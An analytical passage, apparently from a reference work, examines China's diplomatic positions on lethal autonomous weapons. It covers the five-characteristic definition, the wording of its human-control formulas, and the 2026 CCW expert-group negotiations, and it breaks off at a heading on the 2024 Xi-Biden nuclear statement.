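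Under the 2018 paper, a weapon that lacked one of the characteristics was not a LAWS, so the talks had no reason to deal with it. Under the 2022 paper, such a weapon could be a LAWS and still be acceptable. China would still ban roughly the same weapons, but it now agreed that other weapons need rules too. This change is consistent with the view of Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the gap between states narrowed in 2022. The concession was limited, though, because China wanted each country to choose its own measures "based on their own national situation".

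The UN issued the 2022 paper in English only. China's July 2022 version of the same text is headed "Unofficial Translation", so a Chinese original presumably exists, but its wording is unconfirmed. The Chinese terms in the table below are therefore the usual equivalents, not quotations. The comparison with 2018 uses the English wording from Qiao-Franco and Bode's *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023).

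| Characteristic | Usual Chinese | China's test in 2022 | Change since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | 致命性 | The weapon has enough lethal payload and means | None of substance |
| Autonomy | 自主性 | No person intervenes or has control during the entire task | None |
| Impossibility of termination | 不可终止性 | Once the weapon starts, there is no way to end the operation | In 2018, no way to end "the device" |
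| Indiscriminate killing | 滥杀性 | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | In 2018, "indiscriminate effects" |
| Evolution | 进化性 | The weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | None of substance |

Some of these differences may come from the translators. If the change from "device" to "operation" was deliberate, it would matter for a swarm, since an operator might be able to call off an attack without being able to switch off every drone.

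### How demanding each characteristic is

Lethality is harder to apply as a test than it seems. China uses it to keep the talks on weapons that kill, and argues that a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without causing humanitarian concern because its autonomy is not part of the "killing chain". But two paragraphs later China describes that chain as observation, orientation, decision and action, and reconnaissance is a form of observation. A drone that finds people for a missile battery to hit helps determine who dies, even if it carries no explosives.

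Autonomy has to last for "the entire process of executing a task". A single human decision during that process would therefore take a weapon out of the unacceptable class, but it is unclear when the process begins. China also writes that autonomy helps weapons to complete missions "assigned by human beings". If assigning the mission counts as control, no weapon that a person sends into battle is autonomous in this sense. It is more sensible to read the process as beginning at launch, because some weapons could then still meet the criterion.

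China sets no time limit for termination and does not specify who must be able to end the operation. An order that takes ten minutes to reach the weapon still ends the operation, even if the weapon has hit something by then. A designer could also fit a timer that destroys the weapon after an hour and argue that the weapon can be terminated, although nobody could stop it before then.

Indiscriminate killing is the characteristic a weapon is least likely to have by accident. A weapon that mistakes one bus in ten for a troop carrier is dangerous, but it does not kill "regardless of" its target, because it is designed to tell the two apart. A weapon that attacked anything would threaten its own side, and few commanders would want one. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, so any weapon that meets this test is probably unlawful even without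 a new protocol.

To meet the evolution criterion, a weapon must learn by interacting with its environment, and the results must go beyond what people expected. Training software on pictures before a war does not count. Because the criterion depends partly on people's expectations, a manufacturer could warn in the manual that the weapon may develop new tactics and then claim that nothing it did was unexpected. An inspector would also struggle to apply the test in advance, since unexpected behavior is hard to list. The missile researchers who hoped for "self-evolution" in future guided weapons would not necessarily be breaking this rule, because they wanted the weapons to learn.

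China seems to have recognised part of the problem. In the 2022 paper it encourages "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", though not on the other three characteristics. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on soldiers who command robots, calls the 2018 criteria "technologically and logically implausible".

### What makes a weapon acceptable

People usually count four conditions for an acceptable autonomous weapon: it is always under human control, it can be used in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner", people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with humanitarian law, including the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

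In this paper, China defines human control by the other three of its four requirements. After requiring that acceptable weapons always be under human control, it continues with "It means" and lists reliability, a way to suspend the weapon and compliance with the law. A person does not have to approve each target, so a highly autonomous weapon can qualify while a person only watches. This is why Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), thinks the Chinese position is closer to a human on the loop than to direct approval of every targeting decision.

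"Manageable" may be a weak translation. China's later Chinese-language submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* ("Document submitted by China under General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) on the opportunities and challenges of military applications of AI"), calls for AI to be "安全、可靠、可控" ("secure, reliable and controllable"). If the 2022 paper also used 可控, the English version loses some of the meaning, because people can manage a risk without being able to stop its source. Neither term comes with a specified test, failure rate or inspector.

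The most concrete promise in the paper is that humans can suspend the weapon "at any time". Taken literally, this includes a missile's entire flight and any period when an enemy is jamming the radio, but it does not guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake in time.

The condition on humanitarian law adds no new duty, since that law already applies to every weapon. But it does mean that whether a weapon is acceptable can depend on where it is used. A gun that fires at fast objects may be lawful on the open ocean but unlawful beside a busy airport.

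China supports "tiered and categorized regulation" of the acceptable class. The Chinese term is probably 分级分类, which Wang uses for his own scheme. Wang wanted an international protocol on meaningful human control, whereas China leaves the measures for this class to each government. A government could therefore judge its own weapon acceptable without having to convince others. China suggests that governments compare their practices through case studies, scenario workshops and similar exchanges.

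### Human-machine interaction in Chinese diplomacy

China also asks states to carry out "necessary human-machine interaction throughout the life cycle" of these weapons. China did not coin the term "human-machine interaction". By August 2018, France and the United States had each submitted a paper to the GGE with it in the title, and the chair had compiled states' views on the subject.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) quotes a passage from the group's 2018 discussions on the need for measures against indiscriminate harm caused by "a breakaway from human control". According to the passage, developing these measures requires further clarification of concepts such as "human judgment" and "meaningful human control", the standard campaigners prefer. The fear of a breakaway closely resembles the fear behind China's five characteristics. However, it is unconfirmed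 whether the Chinese delegation proposed the wording, or whether China's own 2018 paper accepted meaningful human control as a standard or treated it, as this passage does, as an idea that still needed work.

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the 2022 paper. Mako nevertheless says China holds to that standard in its GGE statements, citing China's insistence that weapons must always remain under human control. This reading is a little generous, since an operator can have an off-switch at all times and still lack meaningful control.

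In the Chinese paper, the interaction that is "necessary" depends on the operational environment and the weapon's characteristics. Because "interaction" covers any exchange with a system, a state could count programming and testing a weapon as interaction and have no contact with it in flight. The requirement that the weapon can be suspended at any time rules this out, so the wording on interaction adds little control beyond what the paper already required. That wording does extend responsibility to developers, who, like users, must receive training and follow ethical and legal rules.

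Qiao-Franco and Bode found that China's understanding of human-machine interaction has "many shades of grey". They attribute this to the competing practices of Chinese actors in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. Each field produces its own ideas of how much people should control and how much machines may do. On this account, the diplomatic language is loose partly because Chinese institutions want different things from autonomy.

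### One combination out of 32

If each of the five characteristics is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations. Half of them describe non-lethal devices, which are not a concern in these talks. Of the 16 lethal combinations, China proposes prohibiting only the one in which all five characteristics are present.

An ordinary anti-personnel landmine would meet four of the five tests, if one overlooks that engineers would call it automatic (自动) and not autonomous (自主). It is lethal, nobody intervenes after a soldier buries it, many types cannot be switched off, and it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. It fails only the last test, evolution, because it does not learn. Other treaties deal with mines, so China is not leaving them unregulated. But the example suggests that existing weapons stay out of the unacceptable class largely because of evolution, the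 characteristic with the vaguest test.

China introduces the list with "should include but not limited to", but does not explain how additions would affect the ban. If an unacceptable weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further. If another characteristic could make a weapon unacceptable on its own, the ban could expand to cover, for example, weapons that target people.

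The next paragraph of the paper has a similar gap. China writes that weapons with all five characteristics "clearly" have "anti-human characteristics". The odd English may come from 反人类, which also appears in a Chinese term for crimes against humanity. Strictly speaking, China says that having all five characteristics is enough for a ban, but it never says that having four is not enough. Most critics assume it meant this too, which is fair, since it proposes no other ban.

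### Four weapons and the gap between the classes

A weapon that escapes the ban is not automatically acceptable, because the acceptable class has conditions of its own. Four hypothetical weapons show what happens in between:

- **The loitering munition** searches an area for one model of enemy radar and dives at the first it finds. It has no data link, so nobody can recall it.
- **The ship-defence gun** is in its self-firing mode, with a sailor watching who can stop it.
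- **The swarm** attacks military vehicles in a set zone. Its operator could call it off until the enemy jammed the link, and it is carrying on.
- **The learning weapon** is an armed drone that revises its own target recognition during missions. Its operator has a working stop command.

| Test | Loitering munition | Ship-defence gun | Jammed swarm | Learning weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
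| Autonomous for the entire task | Yes, counting from launch | No | Only since the jamming | No |
| Impossible to terminate | Yes | No | Yes, while the jamming lasts | No |
| Kills indiscriminately | No | No | No | Not at first |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | No | Possibly |
| **All five, so prohibited** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Secure, credible, reliable, manageable | Doubtful after launch | Yes, if tests support it | Doubtful | Doubtful, since it changes after testing |
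| People can suspend it at any time | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Complies with humanitarian law | Depends on the area | Depends on nearby aircraft | Depends on the zone | Depends on what it has learned |
| Always under human control | No | Yes | No | Only if it stays reliable |
| **Class** | **Neither** | **Acceptable** | **Neither** | **Acceptable or neither** |

The loitering munition is the clearest case of a weapon that belongs to no class. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) traces homing torpedoes and missiles that nobody can recall back to the Second World War, but a person decides which target those weapons destroy, while the loitering munition selects a radar to attack on its own. China might reply that the operator controls the munition by choosing the area and the type of target. That argument would be respectable under some other standard,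 but it fails under the requirement that the weapon can be "suspended by human beings at any time".

The gun most easily qualifies as acceptable, provided that its crew can react in time. The United States takes a similar view of such systems. According to Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, it cited the Phalanx gun, the Aegis weapon system and the Patriot air defence system as examples of how autonomy can improve defence under appropriate human judgment. China asked the GGE to distinguish defensive from offensive autonomous weapons, and those that attack equipment from those that attack people. Unfortunately, it did not attach different rules to these categories, even though the distinctions would help to explain why hardly anyone objects to the gun.

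The swarm was arguably acceptable when it took off, and the enemy then changed its class. Its designers could have programmed it to fly home or disarm itself if the link failed. That would be a sensible precaution, although software, not a person, would then suspend the attack. China tells states to take account of "the confrontation on the modern battlefields", which presumably includes jamming, but does not explain whether they should respond with stricter fail-safes or more tolerance for weapons that continue on their own.

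In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation demonstrated Atlas, a swarm system in which one operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones. Mako's *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports the claim that the drones could distinguish targets, divide up tasks and strike by themselves. Under China's own conditions, Atlas would be acceptable only if the operator could suspend all 96 drones at any moment, and that ability is unconfirmed. Mako found little public evidence that the makers of China's armed export drones had built in abort functions from the start, but Chinese firms publish so little about design that such functions could exist anyway.

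If its learning does exceed expectations, the learning weapon meets one more of the five characteristics than the gun, but it remains far from the ban. Its weak point is reliability, because the software an inspector approved in January would have changed by March. A state that took "reliable" seriously would have to retest the weapon repeatedly or stop it from learning in the field, but another state could accept the original test and still claim to follow the Chinese paper.

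### The charge that the ban covers almost nothing

Mako calls the threshold "remarkably narrow" and says that China kept it unchanged in its contributions through the 2025 sessions. The threshold leaves out many weapons with substantial autonomy, including ones that China is developing. These weapons could still fail to distinguish civilians from fighters or to weigh expected civilian harm, and he argues that it would then be harder to decide which person should be held responsible. Qiao-Franco and Bode likewise say that China sets an extremely high threshold for legal regulation.

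The criticism of the ban is convincing. It is less fair to the acceptable class, for which China explicitly requires distinction, proportionality and precaution. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians would not qualify for urban combat, regardless of which of the five characteristics it had. But the state that owns the weapon decides whether it qualifies. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review new weapons, but China reveals very little about its reviews. Mako adds that other major powers are also secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building.

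Chinese delegates whom Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed rejected the idea that the definition was narrow. They thought rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. The blinding-laser protocol that China cites makes this a serious argument, because it shows that states can agree to outlaw a weapon on moral grounds. A ban would be much harder once an army depends on the weapon.

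But the delegates' answer covers only part of the list. A weapon with no human oversight would have autonomy, and perhaps nobody could terminate it, but it need not kill indiscriminately or evolve. Suppose the United States or China built a drone that worked entirely alone, recognised soldiers well and never changed its software. The delegates' list would not prohibit it, even though it is what they said they feared. They have a good case for banning weapons before anyone fields them, but it doesn't justify banning only weapons that have all five characteristics.

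Campaigners have used the same precedent to argue for a wider ban. In *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch also expected fully autonomous weapons within years, not decades, and wanted to prohibit weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. That ban would cover the drone in the last paragraph.

Some developing countries object to having a class of acceptable autonomous weapons at all. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues report that these countries think people must never give a machine the power to kill, however perfect it is. Cuba and Pakistan complained that the CCW exists to restrict weapons, not to discuss the advantages of military AI. China, by contrast, writes that autonomy can help weapons survive and adapt, and that military AI should reduce casualties among soldiers and protect civilians. On this point, its paper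 is closer to the American position than to that of many countries China claims to speak for.

The narrow ban suits a country that is developing autonomous weapons and wants others to see it as responsible. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) describes the strategic use of ambiguity as one of three principles in China's domestic debate, and as a way to balance international cooperation against national security. Even if the ambiguity is deliberate, Qiao-Franco and Bode's explanation may also be true. Diplomats may sincerely want a ban while the defence industry wants swarms, and a list that prohibits a weapon nobody has built lets both continue their work.

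### The Red Cross and American thresholds

Most definitions of LAWS, like the one in the reference entry *Warfare* (2026), require only two of China's five characteristics, lethality and autonomy. They depend on whether the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, as the Red Cross and American definitions do. All four weapons in the table would be open to discussion under these definitions, although the learning drone would count only if it could choose its own targets.

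The ICRC wants to ban only some of the weapons its definition covers. *Meaningful human command* (2023) summarises the ICRC's 2021 position as calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that select and apply force to human targets, and for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. The supervision requirement is close to China's condition that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The loitering munition would meet neither requirement, since nobody can communicate with it after launch.

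Under American policy, the Pentagon could approve that munition after senior review. If China strictly applied its own conditions for acceptable weapons, it would restrict the munition more than the United States does. However, China attaches no penalty to a weapon that fails those conditions and leaves enforcement to the state that owns it.

The three approaches differ most over weapons that target people. If the munition targeted soldiers instead of radars, the ICRC would prohibit it, while the Pentagon could approve it after review. China would have no grounds to prohibit it under the five characteristics if it distinguished soldiers from civilians, but also couldn't call it acceptable if nobody could suspend it.

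## The official formula that people must control weapons

In speeches and at press conferences, Chinese officials usually say that people must control the relevant weapon systems, and rarely list five characteristics. Official translators use "human control" for most versions of this sentence, but the Chinese wording varies more. Between 2021 and 2026, officials variously asked that people control the weapon, lead its use, make the final decision or bear the final responsibility.

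### From the 2021 position paper to the 2025 submission

Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper to the CCW's sixth review conference in December 2021 and called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI (Xinhua, 2021). The English version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), requires human control of the relevant weapon systems, but states need only try to make "human suspension at any time" possible. A separate paragraph on research and development asks governments to treat the human as the "final subject of responsibility", set up an accountability mechanism and train operators. The Chinese wording of these passages is unconfirmed, so the original may not make the same fine distinctions between verbs.

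In 2023 the government issued 全球人工智能治理倡议 ("Global AI Governance Initiative"), which covers all kinds of AI. For military AI, it asks countries, especially major ones, to adopt a 慎重负责的态度 ("prudent and responsible attitude"). This is much weaker than requiring human control, since a ministry could be prudent about a weapon that nobody can recall. Mako writes that the initiative stresses human oversight in military applications, but the sentence on military AI doesn't mention oversight, so his reading must rest on what China wrote about AI in general. The initiative also contains the principle 以人为本 ("people-centred"), which there means that AI should increase human well-being while society stays safe and people keep their rights. The principle does not concern operators or commanders.

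China gave the principle a military meaning in April 2025, when it advocated “以人为本的军事人工智能” ("people-centred military AI") in a submission to the United Nations. It explained in one sentence that countries should always hold that “人类是最终责任主体” ("humans are the final bearers of responsibility"), “确保由人控制相关武器系统” ("ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems"), and respect human dignity and human rights. The submission covers humanitarian law and the reduction of collateral casualties under a different principle, 智能向善 ("AI for good").

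The word 由 marks who performs an action, so 由人控制 means that people do the controlling. The noun 控制 alone does not specify who does. The official English version, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), uses "under human control" for weapon systems, which keeps the reference to humans but drops the active verb.

The vaguest word in the formula is 相关 ("relevant"). China does not list the relevant weapons, which could include all weapons that use AI or only those that can attack by themselves. A government could therefore exempt a missile from the formula by saying it is not a relevant weapon.

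China's 2025 submission omits two safeguards from 2021: human suspension at any time, and human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life. China probably hasn't abandoned them, because it cites the 2021 paper in the submission as its systematic view of the subject. But anyone who quotes only the April 2025 sentence leaves out the human ability to suspend a weapon. China also offered to discuss people-centred military AI further with other countries, which suggests that its diplomats regard the concept as unfinished.

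### The two papers of 27 November 2025

On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office released *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The fourth chapter covers security governance in "emerging fields", where military AI would most naturally appear. It is unconfirmed whether the formula is repeated there and, if so, in what words.

China's *Working paper* (2025), written for that month's meeting of CCW members, has the same date. It repeats the principles "people-centred" and "AI for good" and calls for compliance with humanitarian law, but does not state that people must control weapons. It encourages states to improve their "control capacities" for conventional weapons, but the Chinese word, 管控, here refers to a government managing its arsenal, not to a person directing a machine.

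Lack of space may explain the omission. Much of the working paper is about landmines, and China again cites the 2021 position paper, which does contain the formula. But the working paper was addressed to the members of the one treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, and a government that considered human control a legal red line would have had good reason to repeat the formula there.

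The two language versions also describe the treaty differently. The Chinese text calls the CCW an important platform for “规范” ("regulating") the military use of emerging technologies in the area of LAWS, while the English text calls it a platform for agreeing on "possible recommendations on options". The English wording makes the CCW sound like a body that may suggest rules rather than make them.

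### Three officials in 2026

The defence ministry's March 2026 statement, in which Jiang Bin objected to algorithms holding the power of life and death, has a similar mismatch. In the ministry's bilingual text, the Chinese says only that military applications of AI should be 由人主导 ("led by people"), while the English adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put the added clause in its opening sentence, so foreign readers received a firmer commitment than Chinese readers. The translator may have just used the established formula, but anyone who cites the March statement as the Chinese military's promise to control its weapons is relying on a clause found only in the English.

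In May 2026, Meng Xiangqing led the Chinese delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. He said that the final decision-making authority over weapon systems must remain in human hands, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese for "final decision-making authority" is probably 最终决策权, but this is unconfirmed. Meng also opposed both the development and the use of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. In April 2018, China had proposed banning only the use of fully autonomous weapons, so a ban on Meng's terms would also apply to laboratories and factories. However, he made the remark while answering questions at a conference, so it is weak evidence of a new negotiating position.

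In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, returned to the older wording. He told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", as summarised in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Less than three months later, the Chinese delegation supported a text saying that control need not be constant.

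### Where each phrase places the person

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for six hours and attack any artillery it finds. The official phrases require different things of the commander.

| Phrase | Who used it | What the commander must do | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human control" | Government, 2021; Shen, June 2026 | Keep the drone under some form of human authority | Choose and attack targets within human limits |
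| 由人控制相关武器系统, "people control the relevant weapon systems" | Government, April 2025 | Be the one who controls it, or make sure that another person does | The same, but its own safety software does not count as the control |
| "Human suspension at any time" | Government, 2021 | Be able to interrupt the mission for all six hours | Attack without approval while a stop command can reach it |
| 由人主导, "led by people" | Defence ministry, March 2026 | Set the purpose and direct the operation | Almost anything that serves the purpose |
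| "Final decision-making authority" | Meng, May 2026 | Have the last word, though on what is unclear | Everything before that decision and possibly everything after it |
| 最终责任主体, "final bearer of responsibility" | Government, April 2025 | Answer for the result | Choose and attack targets with nobody able to intervene |

"Final" has two senses in the table. A final decision comes last in time, so its value depends on what happens after it. If the launch is the final decision, the drone may spend six hours choosing targets by itself. If the final decision is whether to fire at a particular gun, the drone has to contact the commander and wait for an answer. Meng didn't say which he meant. He had been talking about AI models that support decisions on war, so he may have been thinking more of headquarters than of drones.

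The phrase "final responsibility" usefully prevents an officer from blaming the software, but it is the weakest of the phrases as a limit on autonomy. A commander can accept full responsibility for a weapon and then lose all contact with it. 人类 ("humans") can also mean humanity in general, so the phrase does not settle whether the commander, the programmer or the general who bought the drone should answer for a mistake. In 2021 China linked responsibility to an accountability mechanism but did not describe the mechanism.

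"People control the weapon system" is stricter, because somebody has to affect what the drone does. It does not settle whether limiting the drone to one valley and six hours is enough. It also concerns the weapon, while lawyers often care more about the attack. The ICRC told the GGE in September 2026 that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon system, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. A commander who chose an empty valley, for example, has a good deal of control over the effects, even if nobody can recall the drone.

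### Does the formula bind anyone?

The formula would impose a duty on a Chinese commander or designer if a law or military regulation specified who must control which weapons and the consequences of failing to do so. It is unconfirmed whether any published Chinese law or PLA regulation does this. The government cites none in the position paper or the April 2025 submission. In the submission, it urges all countries to “建立健全国内法律和规章制度” ("establish and improve domestic laws and regulations") in line with national conditions. If China had already written human control into its military law, the government could have cited that law as an example. But it may have kept quiet out of habit, because the PLA publishes little about how it manages AI-enabled weapons.

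The PLA could have internal orders on human control of weapons. Unpublished orders can bind a drone crew as firmly as published ones, but neither foreign governments nor civilians living near a target can check them.

A public promise can sometimes bind a state without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere. China's formula is unlikely to be binding in this way. French leaders had said what France would do, whereas the Chinese papers mostly set out what "countries" need to do. The papers also leave the relevant weapons undefined, so a court would struggle to find that China intended to be bound, or to say what it was bound to do.

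Chinese commanders have duties under humanitarian law whatever the status of the formula, because those duties come from treaties that China joined before its officials began using the phrase 由人控制. At present the formula is best described as a policy that China recommends to all states, including itself.

### Choosing the target and choosing the moment

The GGE's last session before the Review Conference, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, tested the formula better than another speech would have, because delegates had to say which words they could accept in a draft set of elements for a possible instrument. The UN's transcripts of the session are machine-generated, and when delegates spoke in Chinese, the transcripts record the interpreter's English. They are therefore a reasonable guide to China's positions but unreliable for its exact words.

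One dispute was about which weapons count as LAWS. The draft excluded a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair proposed excluding it only if they had also determined "the moment of engagement". Under that wording, a drone sent to attack a particular convoy would count as LAWS if the drone itself determined when to strike.

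China objected to making the moment of engagement a condition, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Chinese delegate said that passively activated weapons had existed since the First World War and that their operators could not know the moment of engagement in advance, so the condition would include many weapons that were not autonomous. China proposed that states might take the moment into account, depending on the operational context. If that failed, it preferred to delete the phrase.

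The argument works for a weapon that lies in wait for one known ship, but less well for an ordinary mine, whose user has not chosen a specific target and so could not use the exclusion anyway. It would also let a person's control end early. If the convoy stops beside a school the day after the launch, the commander has still chosen the target, and the drone is still outside the scope of the talks. Norway saw this problem and wanted the commander to have determined the circumstances of the engagement as well. Singapore replied that nobody can determine those in advance, because the weather changes and the enemy moves, and suggested the phrase "anticipated circumstances".

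Like China, Israel thought the important question was who chose the target. Japan found the "moment" too hard to define and supported an American proposal to refer to the timing of the attack.

On the last day, the chair stated for the record that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets. By that reading, the drone hunting for any artillery in the valley is a LAWS. The definition is far broader than China's five characteristics. China let it pass, but only as a working description that does not prejudge any later agreement.

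### Human control in the draft

The wording on human control had been changing for months. GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) contained a sentence on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved this idea from the draft's section on existing humanitarian law to the section on obligations specific to LAWS. That made it easier for a government to describe human control as something new and so resist it.

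By September the chair was proposing "control and human judgment". Israel liked the change because it thought the old order, "human judgment and control", could lead readers to expect ongoing human control of a weapon in operation. Pakistan's delegate disliked it, arguing that if only the judgment is explicitly human, someone could claim that a machine controls itself. This concern had some basis, since Finland told the same meeting that a system's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack after a human no longer could.

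China sided with Pakistan. It wanted human control to be the core of the provision and regarded judgment as part of that control, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). As a compromise, it supported a return to "human judgment and control". China's position is consistent with 由人控制, which names people as the controllers, and is the clearest case of the slogan affecting what China asked for.

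China was much less demanding about what the controllers must be able to do. It supported a statement that human control does not mean constant control, which was a common position. Norway and Denmark accepted it too, though neither wanted a weak text. Singapore defended it with the example of air defence, where people have too little time to intervene. The statement can be reconciled with Shen's "at all times" if control means that limits set by people apply throughout the mission, but it is harder to reconcile with a promise that people can suspend the weapon at any time.

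China's comments on the practical measures went further:

| Measure in the draft | What China asked for | What China had written earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of targets, duration, area and scale | Keep only the types of targets | Human-machine interaction suited to the combat environment (2021) |
| Only a human may change, or authorise a change to, the mission's parameters | A rethink, because this might imply constant control | Weapons "must be under human control" (2021) |
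| An ability to deactivate the weapon | Deactivation and self-destruction capabilities built in "as needed" | "Human suspension at any time" (2021) |
| A responsible chain of command, with details of its legal tasks | Accept "responsible", delete the details | Humans as final bearers of responsibility (2021 and 2025) |

The most revealing request concerns deactivation. China sensibly said that designers should consider it during development, since some small weapons switch themselves off when they lose contact. But automatic shutdown does not give a person the ability to suspend a weapon, and the phrase "as needed" lets the developer decide that a particular weapon needs neither. A fire-and-forget munition with no data link could meet this standard, although it fails the 2021 one.

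On duration and area, China argued that the legality of an attack depends on distinction and precaution, and that commanders can meet these requirements in different ways on different battlefields. The ICRC had already answered most of this in the same debate. Its delegate said the draft set no maximum area or time and required only that users be able to impose such limits, as armed forces already do. The ICRC wanted to go further and restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a house that fighters are using may be a civilian home again by the time the weapon arrives. China's willingness to keep limits on target types overlaps slightly with this proposal. But without limits on time and place, the commander of the valley drone would lose the two means people use to control most autonomous weapons that can't be recalled.

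China's objection on mission parameters is harder to judge. China worried that the draft excluded "reliable authorization" by humans, but as Israel quoted the clause, it allowed a change that a human had "executed or authorized". China may have wanted the text to say clearly that a commander can authorise changes in advance, for example by letting a swarm extend its search if the enemy moves. A person would then approve a range of behaviour before launch and might not learn what the swarm had done until afterwards.

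China also said that countries understand legal obligations differently, that these are internal affairs, and that no uniform standard is possible. This is an ordinary defence of sovereignty when applied to the details of a chain of command, but applying it to human control itself would make the formula meaningless, because each government could certify its own compliance. China had taken a similar position in 2022, when it left the regulation of acceptable weapons to each state.

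Other governments wanted an even looser text. Israel asked for measures that states "can include, where appropriate", and Canada did not consider the measures cumulative obligations. Pakistan, by contrast, wanted them to be mandatory. Its delegate said that a commander may act with great care and still be unable to affect what the weapon does. This is a serious problem for China's position, which puts people in charge but makes several of their means of control optional.

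### What the experts adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph containing the word "shall", which some delegations found too much like a treaty. Austria regretted losing the paragraph's provisions on manufacturing. The December text would have told states not to make or acquire lethal autonomous weapons systems that nobody can use lawfully, so the revision removed a duty that applies before any battle. The chair sent the paragraphs on human control to informal talks that evening, and what China said there is unconfirmed.

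The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. China therefore did not block the report, though it seems to have lost the argument about word order. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey's delegate still referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates that day to attach "human" to both terms. Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep the ability to deactivate the weapon and the requirement that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, two of the measures that China had tried to loosen.

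Turkey put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. It also said that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a human authorised beforehand, which is close to what China had wanted. But China's acceptance of the report does not prove that it shares Turkey's understanding.

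The elements are not a treaty, as France and Portugal reminded the meeting, so a state that ignored them would not be breaking an agreement. But other governments can quote them if China later objects to wording it did not block.

### Votes and the Review Conference

China's position on a treaty has been steady. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and Meng repeated the condition in May 2026. China wants states to agree first on a working description of the weapons and on what the rules should cover. This order is reasonable, but it also lets China favour a treaty in principle without negotiating one for as long as it considers the conditions immature.

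The General Assembly's votes put some pressure on this position, because any state can propose a resolution there and a majority can pass it. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument. The Lieber Institute reports that 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The abstention is weak evidence of China's view on human control, since a state can accept the principle but object to the faster timetable the majority wanted.

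In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution, with 163 states calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. China's vote is unconfirmed. A yes vote would have been a real change, because the resolution called for negotiations without waiting for China to declare the conditions mature.

Before the Review Conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. Anews lists the United States and Russia, but not China, among the powers that reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. What the Chinese delegation said at the conference is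 unconfirmed. Because the CCW works by consensus, China must at least have chosen not to block the outcome.

The result suits China's stated preference, since it keeps the subject in the CCW and postpones the question of a binding treaty. But China will also find it harder to argue that conditions are immature, because the experts have now agreed on a working description of LAWS, one of the two things China said had to come first. In 2028 the experts are due to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. If China still considers the conditions immature then, it will have to explain which ones are missing.

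## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

China wants conditions to mature before it negotiates a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it has agreed with the United States that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden reached this agreement in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement an important first step.

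### The Chinese and American texts

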